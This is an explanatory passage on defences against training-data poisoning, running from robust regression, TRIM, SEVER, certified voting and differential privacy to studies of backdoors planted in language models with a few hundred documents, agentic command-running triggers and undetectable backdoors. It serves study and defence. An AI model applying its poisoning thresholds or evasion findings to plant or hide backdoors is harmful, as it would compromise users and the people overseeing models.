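Diagnostics miss some bad records and flag many good ones, so analysts also use robust estimators. The results of these fitting methods can change only by a limited amount when a limited share of the data is arbitrary. They don't need to identify every bad record, as long as the ones they miss have little effect.

### Breakdown points

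An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of records an attacker must control to move the result as far as they like. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) gives it as 0 for the mean, because a single record is enough, and 50% for the median, the highest possible value.

A high breakdown point rules out unlimited damage, but the damage can still be large. Suppose genuine warfarin doses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 milligrams, and an attacker adds only extremely high doses. At a poisoning rate of 4.8%, the median moves to the 52.5th percentile of the genuine doses, which is 0.9 milligrams too high. At 20% the error is 4.8 milligrams, and at 40% it is 14.5. The median is also less accurate than the mean on clean data, with a standard error about 1.25 times as large.

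Huber regression changes the loss so that large residuals count for less. For a residual e and a threshold δ, the loss is

e² if |e| ≤ δ, and 2δ|e| − δ² otherwise

Beyond the threshold δ, the loss grows linearly, so a record's influence on the fit stops increasing. Analysts often set δ to 1.345 times the standard deviation of the noise, which makes standard errors on clean data about 3% larger than with least squares. In the five-record example, this threshold gives a slope of about 0.45, compared with 0.325 for least squares and a true slope of 0.50.

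Huber's loss limits the effect of a large residual but not the effect of leverage. A record's pull on the slope is its residual, capped at δ, multiplied by its distance from the average input. The distances of the 100 clean records from x = 0.5 add up to 25, so their combined pull is at most 25δ. A single bad record at x = 26 can have a pull of 25.5δ, so the fitted line has to pass within δ of that record, whatever its outcome. If attackers can choose any input, the breakdown point of Huber regression is zero, the same as for least squares. A range check on the inputs removes this weakness.

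RANSAC, short for random sample consensus, fits a model to a small random sample, counts how many other records lie close to it, and repeats this with new samples. It keeps a model that fits most of the records. At least one sample must contain no bad records. At a poisoning rate of 4.8%, two records, enough to define a line, are both clean 91% of the time. The warfarin model has 168 coefficients, so it needs at least 168 records, which are all clean only about once in 3,600 draws. At a rate of 20%, a clean draw practically never happens. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) concludes that RANSAC can tolerate only a share of outliers that shrinks in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of inputs.

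Least trimmed squares looks for the line that minimises the squared residuals of a chosen number of records and ignores the rest. If it keeps about half the records, its breakdown point is close to 50%, even when attackers choose the inputs. If it keeps 95%, the breakdown point is about 5%. Discarding good records is costly, however. With normal noise and no poison, the standard error grows as follows:

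| Share of records discarded | Standard error compared with least squares |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times |
| 20% | 1.7 times |
| 40% | 2.8 times |
| 50% | 3.7 times |

### The error that remains

No estimator can remove the effect of poison completely, even with unlimited data. Suppose the average genuine dose is either 29.1 or 30.9 milligrams, again with a standard deviation of 15. The bell curves for the two cases differ over only 5% of their area. For every 100 genuine records, an attacker can add five that fill in the missing part of the other curve, so that the combined data look the same in both cases. Any average the analyst reports is therefore wrong by at least 0.9 milligrams in one of them. This matches the median's worst error at the same poisoning rate, so no method can improve on the median's worst case in this setting.

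The unavoidable error is larger when the analyst knows less about the genuine data. If they know only that the standard deviation is at most 15 milligrams, 1% of patients could really need doses 150 milligrams above everyone else's, which would raise the average by 1.5 milligrams. The analyst can't tell whether such records are genuine or poison, so any estimate will be off by at least about 0.75 milligrams in one case or the other. If they know the genuine doses follow a bell curve, the unavoidable error at the same poisoning rate is only 0.2 milligrams.

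In the first case, the floor is roughly proportional to the share of bad records, ε. In the second, it is proportional to √ε, so cutting the share of bad records to a quarter only halves the error. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove an error bound of order √ε for their own method and think it probably can't be improved without stronger assumptions about the data.

### TRIM

Jagielski and colleagues designed TRIM, a form of trimmed regression that also works with ridge and lasso penalties. The analyst must supply the number of bad records, p, which leaves n good ones. TRIM then:

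1. picks n records at random and fits the model to them;
2. calculates the residuals of all n + p records from that model;
3. keeps the n records with the smallest residuals and refits the model to them;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops changing.

In the five-record example, TRIM starts with 100 of the 105 records. This set includes all five bad records 78% of the time, and the first fitted line is then y = 0.261 + 0.317x on average. The bad records lie 0.58 below this line. A genuine record near x = 1 would need noise of more than four standard deviations to lie that far from it, so the bad records almost always have the five largest residuals. TRIM drops them and refits the line, which gives an average slope of 0.50. The next round selects the same 100 records, so the process stops.

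Repeated refitting also helps against masking, as in the attack with 25 bad records. TRIM starts from a line fitted to all 125 records, and its first round typically drops about 17 bad records and eight genuine ones. Refitting to the remaining records raises the slope from −0.025 to about 0.16, which leaves the remaining bad records further from the line. The second round usually drops all 25 bad records and restores the genuine ones.

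TRIM comes with a bound on the error. Let α be the ratio of bad records to good ones, p/n. For the best possible choice of n records, Jagielski and colleagues prove that at least (1 − α)n genuine records have a mean squared error of no more than

1/(1 − α) × the clean model's loss on all n genuine records

At a ratio of 20%, this is 1.25 times the clean loss, which for ordinary least squares is the mean squared error. The n genuine records are one possible choice, so the best choice has a total loss no larger than theirs. At most p of the records in the best choice are bad, so at least n − p are genuine, and their squared errors add up to no more than that total. Dividing by n − p instead of n gives the factor n/(n − p). At a poisoning rate of 20%, the ratio is 25% and the factor is 1.33.

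The bound covers only some of the genuine records. With 1,000 genuine patients and a ratio of 20%, it sets no limit on the errors for up to 200 of them, who could all belong to one group, such as patients over eighty. The bound also applies only to the best choice of records (the global optimum), and TRIM may find a worse one. Even the five-record example has about 97 million ways to choose 100 records from 105.

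Forty bad records at x = 1 and y = 0, a poisoning rate of 29%, are enough to cause this failure. The line fitted to all 140 records has a slope of −0.15. TRIM's first round drops about 28 genuine records and only 12 bad ones, because many genuine records near x = 1 are further from the line than the bad ones. The slope falls again, and the next round keeps all 40 bad records. TRIM stops at a slope of about −0.37, with a loss about twice that of the 100 genuine records. The best 100 records to keep are still the genuine ones, but TRIM can't reach that choice from its starting point.

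Wen and colleagues address this in Proda, which starts from many small random groups instead of one large one. In the example with 40 bad records, about half of all pairs contain only genuine records, so some of the starting lines would be close to the true one. Proda draws so many groups that at least one is almost certain to be clean. With 50 records per group and a poisoning rate of 20%, it needs about 800,000 groups to keep the chance of failure at one in 100,000. Wen and colleagues had limited computing power, so they cut their data sets to between three and eight inputs for these tests. The results are therefore weak evidence about models as large as the warfarin one.

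Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM against the attacks described earlier. They report in one place that its mean squared error was within 1% of the unpoisoned model's in most experiments, and in another that this was true in all of them. For the lasso on house prices, the error was 6% lower than without poison. TRIM took an average of only 0.02 seconds on that data set.

Older methods sometimes increased the error that poisoning caused. For ridge regression on house prices, poisoning multiplied the error by up to 60. Huber regression made this error 3.28 times worse, and Reject On Negative Impact made it 18% worse. RANSAC reduced the error, but only to 4.66 times that of the original model. These methods worked poorly because the poisoned records resembled genuine ones. Swamping may also have hurt Huber regression, which gives less weight to records with large residuals.

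### SEVER

SEVER, by Diakonikolas and colleagues, is a method for finding records that pull the model in the same direction. It starts with an ordinary fit and calculates each record's gradient, which for linear regression is the record's inputs multiplied by its prediction error. It subtracts the average gradient from each one and finds the direction in which the results vary most. It scores each record by the square of what remains of its gradient in that direction, removes the records with the highest scores, refits the model and repeats.

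Bad records must pull hard in a consistent direction to move a model far, and together they make the gradients vary unusually in that direction. With hundreds of inputs, each of these records can look normal if judged only by the size of its residual or its distance from the average input. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that simple outlier removal tolerates only about a 1/√d share of bad records, where d is the number of inputs. SEVER's error bound doesn't grow with d, provided that the genuine gradients don't vary too much.

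The theory can require an impractical amount of data. For linear regression, the number of records the theorem requires grows with d⁵/ε², where d is the number of inputs and ε is the fraction of bad records. For the warfarin model, with 167 inputs and 10% bad records, d⁵/ε² is about 13 trillion, before multiplying by an unstated constant.

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested a simpler version of SEVER on real data. They predicted the activity of drug compounds from 410 inputs and added bad records equal to 10% of the clean ones. The mean squared error was 1.42 with SEVER and 1.51 to 2.33 with the other methods, compared with 1.23 without poison. On a spam filter with 1% bad records, the worst attack on each method produced an error rate of 7.3% for SEVER and 13.4% to 20.5% for the others, compared with 3% without poison.

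When the share of poisoned emails rose to 3%, six of 48 attacks on the spam filter did much more damage, with error rates of up to 13.5%. Some poisoned emails had no effect on the first fit because the filter already classified them as the attacker had labelled them. SEVER could detect these only after it had removed others. A third round of removal brought the error in all six cases down to at most 7.4%.

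### Poison that looks ordinary

The attacks used to test TRIM were designed only to do as much damage as possible. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) argue that a real attacker would also try to avoid detection, because the victim can throw away a training set that looks tampered with. They tested attacks with different trade-offs between damage and stealth, at poisoning rates of up to 45%. The attacker knew the training data but not which defence the victim used.

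The models predicted loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances. Each defence was scored by how much it reduced the test error compared with no defence, so a negative figure means that the defended model did worse. The less conspicuous attacks did less damage to an undefended model, but TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER gave little protection against them. When the attacker cared almost entirely about staying inconspicuous, most of the defences made the model worse. Small neural networks gave similar results.

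Some of the defences also failed against the more aggressive attacks, particularly when many records were bad. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain poisoning rate, genuine records have larger errors than the poison. In a simulated example, TRIM began to fail at a poisoning rate of about 24%, even though it was given the correct number of bad records.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set the older defences that need a poisoning rate, including TRIM and SEVER, to reject 40% of the records, whatever the true rate was. At low rates, most of the rejected records were therefore genuine, which probably made these defences look worse. Discarding 40% of clean data can nearly triple the standard error, as the table for trimmed regression shows. The setting doesn't explain the results for Huber regression, which doesn't use a poisoning rate and still did badly on three of the four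 data sets.

Most of these methods need to know the poisoning rate, and an organisation under attack usually doesn't know it. If TRIM is set for five bad records when there are 25, its first round usually drops five genuine records near x = 1. The slope then falls from −0.025 to about −0.07, so the defence helps the attacker. Wen and colleagues suggest assuming a rate of 20% when the true rate is unknown. This is safer against poison, but on clean data it makes the standard error of a trimmed fit about 1.7 times as large.

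### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, which does not need a poisoning rate. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a mean μ and a variance:

σ² = estimated noise + uncertainty about the coefficients

BayesClean keeps records close to the predicted mean and rejects the rest. In the experiments, the limit was half a standard deviation for every data set and poisoning rate. Poisoned records that fit the line badly increase the estimated noise, which widens the accepted range, so the number of rejected records depends on the data.

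The paper describes a band around the prediction, but its printed formula compares |y| with |μ + 0.5σ|. Taken literally, that rule would keep every bad record in the running example, because their outcomes are 0. With a symmetric band, the average slopes are approximately:

| Bad records | Poisoning rate | Least squares | TRIM, given the correct number | BayesClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8% | 0.325 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
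| 25 | 20.0% | −0.025 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 28.6% | −0.15 | −0.37 | 0.08 |

BayesClean rejects all the bad records in each case but doesn't recover the true slope of 0.50. It keeps the genuine records that lie near the poisoned line, and these pull the refitted line towards it. TRIM does much better at the two lower rates but much worse at the highest.

In the experiments on real data, BayesClean was competitive with other methods against aggressive attacks at low poisoning rates. It did better than most once the rate passed 20–30%, including against inconspicuous attacks. DUTI, which uses a small set of trusted records, also did well except on house prices. BayesClean's narrow band is a drawback because, if the noise is normal and there is no poison, only 38% of the records lie within half a standard deviation of the prediction.

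### Voting across partitions

A certified defence guarantees that a prediction can't change unless the attacker alters more than a stated number of training records. Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed one for classifiers, called Deep Partition Aggregation. It divides the training set into separate partitions, using a hash function (a fixed rule that turns a record's contents into a number) to assign each record. It then trains one model on each partition and combines their predictions by vote.

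Each record belongs to one partition, so adding or removing it can change only one model's vote. Suppose 25 models predict whether a dose is safe, and yes leads by 16 votes to 9, a margin of seven. In the worst case, each corrupted record switches one vote from yes to no, which reduces the lead by two. Three such records leave a result of 13 to 12, and a fourth reverses it. In general, k corrupted records cannot reverse a lead of 2k + 1 votes.

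In this scheme, changing an existing record counts as two corruptions, because the new contents may change the record's hash and move it from one partition to another. The lead of seven votes is therefore guaranteed to survive three added records but only one altered record.

The guarantee requires no assumptions about the data or the type of model, and it holds even if the training set already contains poison. If the winning answer leads by seven votes and the attacker has added at most three records, the same system trained without those records would have given the same answer. That answer could still be wrong, because the guarantee covers only the effect of the poison. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger doesn't work without poisoned training data.

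The main cost is accuracy, since each model learns from only a fraction of the records. Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits, photographs of ten kinds of object and German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of added or removed images at which half the test images were still both correctly classified and certified:

| Data set | Training images | Partitions | Accuracy without poison | Certified changes |
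|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Objects | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Objects | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Objects | 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

Using more partitions raises the largest possible lead in the vote, but it makes each model weaker and the votes more divided. For the object photographs, the best certificate covers nine poisoned images out of 50,000 training images, or 0.02%, and the combined vote misclassifies three in ten images.

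Much less accuracy is lost if the attacker can change only labels. Levine and Feizi's second method trains each model on all the images but on the labels from only one partition. On the object photographs, 1,000 partitions then gave an accuracy of 89.0% and a certificate of 392 changed labels. To get the same benefit, the hospital would need a similar restriction on attackers, such as taking its inputs from a trusted system.

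Later methods use the data more efficiently. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each record in several overlapping training sets, which Hammoudeh and Lowd describe as a slight improvement in the certificates. Hammoudeh and Lowd also extend voting to regression by taking the median of the models' predictions. If T models make predictions, with T odd, and m of them are at or below a chosen limit, the number of added or removed records that can't push the median above it is

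R = m − (T + 1)/2

With 25 models and 20 predictions of at most 40 milligrams, R is 20 − 13, or seven. In their experiments, Hammoudeh and Lowd could guarantee up to 50% of predictions when 1% of the training set was corrupted, and up to 30% when 4% was.

When a model has many inputs, its training data can be split into only a few partitions. Ordinary least squares with 168 coefficients needs at least 168 records in each partition, so 1,400 patients can fill at most eight. With seven models, R can be at most three, or about 0.2% of the records. The hospital could get more partitions by using a simpler model or a stronger penalty, but either would change its predictions on clean data.

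### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a result. Researchers developed it to protect personal data, but the same limit applies to a poisoned record. The training method adds random noise so that, for any two data sets that differ in one record, the probability that the trained model falls in any given set differs by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller value of the privacy parameter ε means stronger protection.

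Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, derive a limit on poisoning from this definition. If an attacker changes k records, then

expected harm with poison ≤ e^(kc) × expected harm without it

where harm is any measure that can't be negative, such as the squared error on future patients. With c = 0.1, an attacker needs to change at least seven records to double the expected harm. Five changed records can multiply it by at most 1.65, but for 25 the limit is 12, and for 70 it is about 1,100. The guarantee therefore has little practical value against more than a few records. Ma and colleagues confirmed that attacks succeed with enough poison, although the attacks they tried did less damage than the theory allows.

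This approach limits the effect on the whole model, so one calculation covers every prediction. A voting certificate must be calculated separately for each prediction, but it guarantees that answer. Differential privacy limits only the harm averaged over the random noise, so the model from a single training run could be worse than that average.

The added noise can make an average much less accurate. Suppose the hospital limits recorded doses to between 0 and 100 milligrams and averages 1,000 of them. Changing one record can move the average by at most 0.1 milligrams. For c = 0.1, a standard method adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 milligrams, about three times the ordinary sampling error of 0.47 milligrams.

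If an attacker changes ten records from about 30 milligrams to 100, the average rises by 0.7 milligrams. The noise makes this shift hard to see in a single result but doesn't reduce it. With 100,000 records, the hospital needs only 0.014 milligrams of noise, but poisoning 1% of them still raises the average by 0.7 milligrams, 50 times the size of the noise.

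## What if the poison changes the model only on chosen inputs?

Because ordinary test data don't contain a backdoor's trigger, a backdoored model can pass every test of average accuracy, even on a trusted holdout.

### An error in one input out of 10,000

Suppose an attacker gives the warfarin model a backdoor that adds 60 milligrams to the predicted weekly dose. The trigger is a combination of field values that one genuine patient in 10,000 has. The model's errors otherwise have a standard deviation of 15 milligrams, which gives a mean squared error of 225. Over all patients, the mean squared error becomes

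0.9999 × 225 + 0.0001 × (225 + 60²) = 225.36

This is a rise of 0.16%. On a trusted holdout of 10,000 patients, the standard error of this measure is about 3.2, nearly nine times the rise. The hospital would need about 3 million trusted patients for the rise to reach two standard errors. The problem is just as hard to see in a classifier's accuracy score. If a classifier is right on 95% of ordinary inputs and wrong on every triggered one, its accuracy falls from 95% to 94.99%.

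Checking individual errors helps little. A holdout of 10,000 patients has a 37% chance of containing nobody with the trigger. If it contains one such patient, the error is about 60 milligrams, or four standard deviations, but chance alone produces an average of about 0.6 errors that large in a holdout of this size. The attacker can also choose a combination that no genuine patient has, and then no test set of genuine patients can reveal the poisoning, however large it is. Testing by subgroup works only if the team happens to pick the trigger as one of its groups.

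Researchers who plant a backdoor know the trigger, so they can directly measure the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model behaves as the attacker wants. A model that misbehaves on every input would also score 100%, so researchers test inputs without the trigger too, and sometimes inputs with a similar but incorrect trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can test only ordinary inputs.

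### How little poison large language models need

Large language models learn to predict text from huge collections of documents, many copied from the public web. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of this text, which for the largest models would mean an impractical number of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough regardless of the model's size.

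The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of computing power. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained versions on half and on twice as much text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each training set and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

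The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it without further training. They used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly degraded.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size finished training with a rise of more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the backdoor.

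In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on so far. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, and how quickly it did so depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

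They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later, shorter stage of training on selected examples. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success rate for a given number of poisoned ones. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) supports this result for smaller sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The success rate rose quickly after about 50 poisoned examples and levelled off at around 80% with the trigger, compared with less than 15% without it.

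Souly and colleagues note that they didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining, the initial training on general text, survives the later stages that turn a model into a usable assistant. They also tested only a few simple behaviours, and more complex ones might need more poison.

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues inserted AI-written medical misinformation into the Pile, a popular collection of training text. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system whose researchers ran the study, replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8% increase in harmful completions. The poisoned models' scores on standard benchmarks did not change.

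This attack targeted questions on particular medical topics and used no special trigger phrase. The medical study's 0.001% would be 2.6 million tokens in a training set of 260 billion, the size Souly and colleagues used for their largest model. That is about 1,500 documents of the average length in their study, or about six times as much text as the 250 documents contained.

Alber and colleagues also built a defence that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between medical concepts. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The second figure would be lower if harmful answers were rarer in ordinary use than in the test. The check works without locating the poisoned text or identifying how the attacker inserted it, but it can only assess claims that the knowledge graph covers.

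### When 250 documents were not enough

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest counter-evidence. The backdoor made an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer, which is more complex and dangerous than producing gibberish. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining text, then trained each model on clean data in three later stages before the final test.

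The success rate was 0.0% in all five runs with 250 poisoned documents. These runs covered models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with only one run per setting. When poison made up 0.1% of the text, or roughly 500,000 documents, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command on 92.7% of test prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another. These figures count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. Per attempt, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%.

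Models trained without poison never produced the command. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one averaged 58.3%, so these benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor. The fully trained poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts on versions of the test tasks without the trigger.

Hu and colleagues' results show that 250 documents is not a general threshold for planting a backdoor in a language model. They don't directly contradict the results of Souly and colleagues, who tested a simpler behaviour and did not train their models further. Because Hu and colleagues changed both conditions, their experiment can't show which change made 250 documents insufficient.

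Some of their single runs also fit neither a simple count nor a simple percentage. The following results are for the less effective trigger after all stages of training:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
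| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

The first three rows have the same number of documents, but their success rates differ widely, and the row with the highest percentage of poison has the lowest rate. Chance probably explains part of this. In three other runs, 1.7-billion-parameter models with about ten times as many poisoned documents had success rates of 0.3% to 9.4%, well below the 20.8% in the table.

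### Count or percentage?

The number of poisoned records can matter more than their share of the data, as a regression shows. Suppose the warfarin model has a column that is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and it is 0 for every genuine patient. An attacker adds records with the trigger and doses 60 milligrams above what the clean model predicts. Only the added records contain information about the trigger's effect, so ordinary least squares sets the column's weight to 60 milligrams whether there are 1,000 genuine patients or a million.

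A penalty on large weights creates a minimum useful number of records. If the analyst adds λ times the squared weight to the sum of squared residuals, and there are plenty of genuine patients, the trigger's effect is about

60 × p/(p + λ)

With λ = 10, ten poisoned records add 30 milligrams to the dose and 100 add about 55. The number of genuine records still doesn't affect the result. But this can depend on how the analyst applies the penalty. If it is added to the mean squared error instead of the sum of squared errors, the penalty grows with the data. The effect is then 60 × r/(r + λ), where r is the poisoning rate, so only the percentage of poisoned records matters.

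Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words. The copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered in German in 72% of tests that mentioned Michael, but never when a prompt mentioned another name or none.

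They found a similar effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The attacker's examples were the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, all labelled 7. After training on 500 of these, the classifier labelled only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a ridge regression that has one input for the task and one for the trigger. In the poisoned examples, the two always occur together, so the data can't show which one goes with the unusual behaviour. The penalty favours the task, which is the stronger input and needs a smaller weight. Clean examples of the same task show that it doesn't produce the behaviour by itself, which leaves the trigger. The strength of the resulting backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

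L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, and a and c are the penalties on the task and the trigger. With the values they chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, a set of 5,000 poisoned examples gives a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. With only 500 poisoned examples and the same clean data, it is 0.25. With unlimited clean data, the formula becomes n_p/(n_p + c), which has the same form as the warfarin calculation.

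The formula is a simplified hypothesis and doesn't explain why one of the language models learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned examples and no clean data. Clean data also does not always help the attacker. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions removed the effect. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier work in which backdoors failed when poison made up less than about 5% of the data used to train a model on human preferences.

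For an availability attack, the percentage of poisoned data is the more natural measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted different shares of the training text and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. The rise was roughly proportional to εᵃ, where ε is the poisoning rate and the exponent a changed with model size and during training. They prove that the exponent should generally be 2 for simple smooth models. The five-record regression behaves similarly, since going from one bad record to two multiplies the added error by 3.7. Halder and colleagues did not test backdoors, and they used higher poisoning rates than backdoor studies usually do.

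A team assessing a backdoor risk needs both the number of poisoned documents, which indicates how much an attacker must insert, and their percentage of the training data, which determines how hard they are to find. If all documents are about the same length, a random audit would need to sample about 86,000 documents for the smallest model of Souly and colleagues, and about 1.9 million for the largest, to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the 250 poisoned documents.

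The team also has to test its data in the combination it will use for training. If a supplier's batch contains a backdoor like the one in the number lists, a model trained on that batch alone could look harmless. The danger would appear only after the team added clean data from elsewhere.

### Looking for traces inside the model

Researchers developed the best-known statistical detectors of backdoors in 2018 and 2019, mainly on classifiers. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still lists two of them, spectral signatures and Neural Cleanse (which reconstructs triggers), among the main defences against poisoning.

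Spectral signatures, proposed by Tran and colleagues in 2018, use the model's internal representations. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers before it chooses a label. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and then, for each label:

1. collects the representations of all training records with that label;
2. subtracts their average;
3. finds the direction in which they vary most;
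4. scores each record by its squared distance from the average along that direction.

The defender removes the records with the highest scores and retrains the model. SEVER, described earlier, applies the same idea to gradients.

The method assumes that the trigger leaves a strong common trace in the representations. Suppose poisoned records make up 5% of a label's records, and their average representation lies six standard deviations from that of the genuine ones. The variance along the line between the two averages is then 2.7 times the genuine variance. If this is the direction of greatest variation, poisoned records score about 30 times as high as genuine ones on average. At a share of 0.1%, the variance is only 1.04 times the genuine variance, and ordinary differences between genuine records will usually produce more variation in another direction. The method also needs labels, so it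 can't be applied directly to pretraining text, which has none.

Activation clustering, also from 2018, divides the network's representations for each label into two groups. The method relies on the network assigning the same label to poisoned and genuine records for different reasons. For example, the network may label one image a seven because of its shape and another because of a white patch. If one group is unusually small or far from the other, the defender inspects it.

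A clustering program always returns two groups, so with clean data it may simply separate two ordinary styles of handwriting. It also tends to miss small amounts of poison. In the idealised example above, with the averages still six standard deviations apart and the genuine records equally spread in every direction, the tightest division separates the poison when it makes up 5% of the label's records. Below about 2.5%, the tightest division splits the genuine records instead.

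Both methods look for the poison in the training data, so a buyer who receives only the finished model can't use them. Trigger reconstruction works on the model itself. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 example, searches for the smallest change that would make the model give many inputs the same label, and repeats the search for every label. If one label needs a much smaller change than the rest, that change may be the trigger. The method needs access to the model's weights and a small clean set of inputs. It works best when the trigger is a small, fixed pattern, and it is harder to apply when a model can produce any text instead of choosing from a short list of labels.

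Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, tested how trigger complexity affects reconstruction in language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each backdoor required one to ten separate pieces of text to appear together. Kaneko used PICCOLO, a reconstruction method from 2022, to propose likely triggers, then trained a second model to recognise the trigger from the backdoored model's responses. With one or two pieces, this worked as well as training on examples with known correct labels. With three to eight, it typically needed about three times as many examples. With nine, some runs failed to reach 95% accuracy, and with ten, most did. The search was easier than a real one because it looked for inputs that produce the attacker's response, which a real defender might not know.

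Another approach is to compare the model with one trained on data from a different source. If the second training set does not contain the same poison, the two models should disagree on triggered inputs. Ordinary test data won't reveal this disagreement because it lacks the trigger. The comparison is more useful while the models are in service, when an attacker has to present the trigger to exploit the poisoned model.

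Most disagreements will still be harmless. If two clean models disagree on 5% of inputs and the trigger appears in one input out of 10,000, about 0.2% of disagreements will involve the trigger. The partition voting described earlier uses the majority answer, so nobody has to sort through the disagreements, but it needs many models. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions instead. Whatever the trigger is, the agent must eventually try to run the attacker's command, and a program or a person can block high-risk commands before they run.

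### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

There is a mathematical argument that better detectors won't help against some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank tests the model on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it.

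Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The dishonest company adds a check to the finished model. If part of an application is a valid signature for the rest, the model gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise it behaves as before. Someone who can only submit applications and see the answers would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the altered model differs from the original. This works for any model, but a bank that can inspect the model's code might find the check.

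The second construction withstands inspection but covers only certain simple kinds of model. One is random Fourier features, a method that transforms the inputs using random numbers and then fits a linear model to the results. The company runs the correct training program on the correct data but replaces the random numbers with ones that hide a key. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can tell the resulting model from one trained honestly, even given the weights, the training data and the random numbers. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve a certain problem related to lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for neural networks with one hidden layer, based on a different hard problem.

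In both constructions, the dishonest party trains the model or alters it after training, and a data poisoner usually can't do either. In the second construction, the training data are completely clean, so even a perfect audit of them would find nothing wrong. The theorem is therefore about trusting whoever trains a model, and it doesn't show that poisoned data are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted through poisoning would probably fail to meet their definition, because methods such as spectral signatures can find traces of them.

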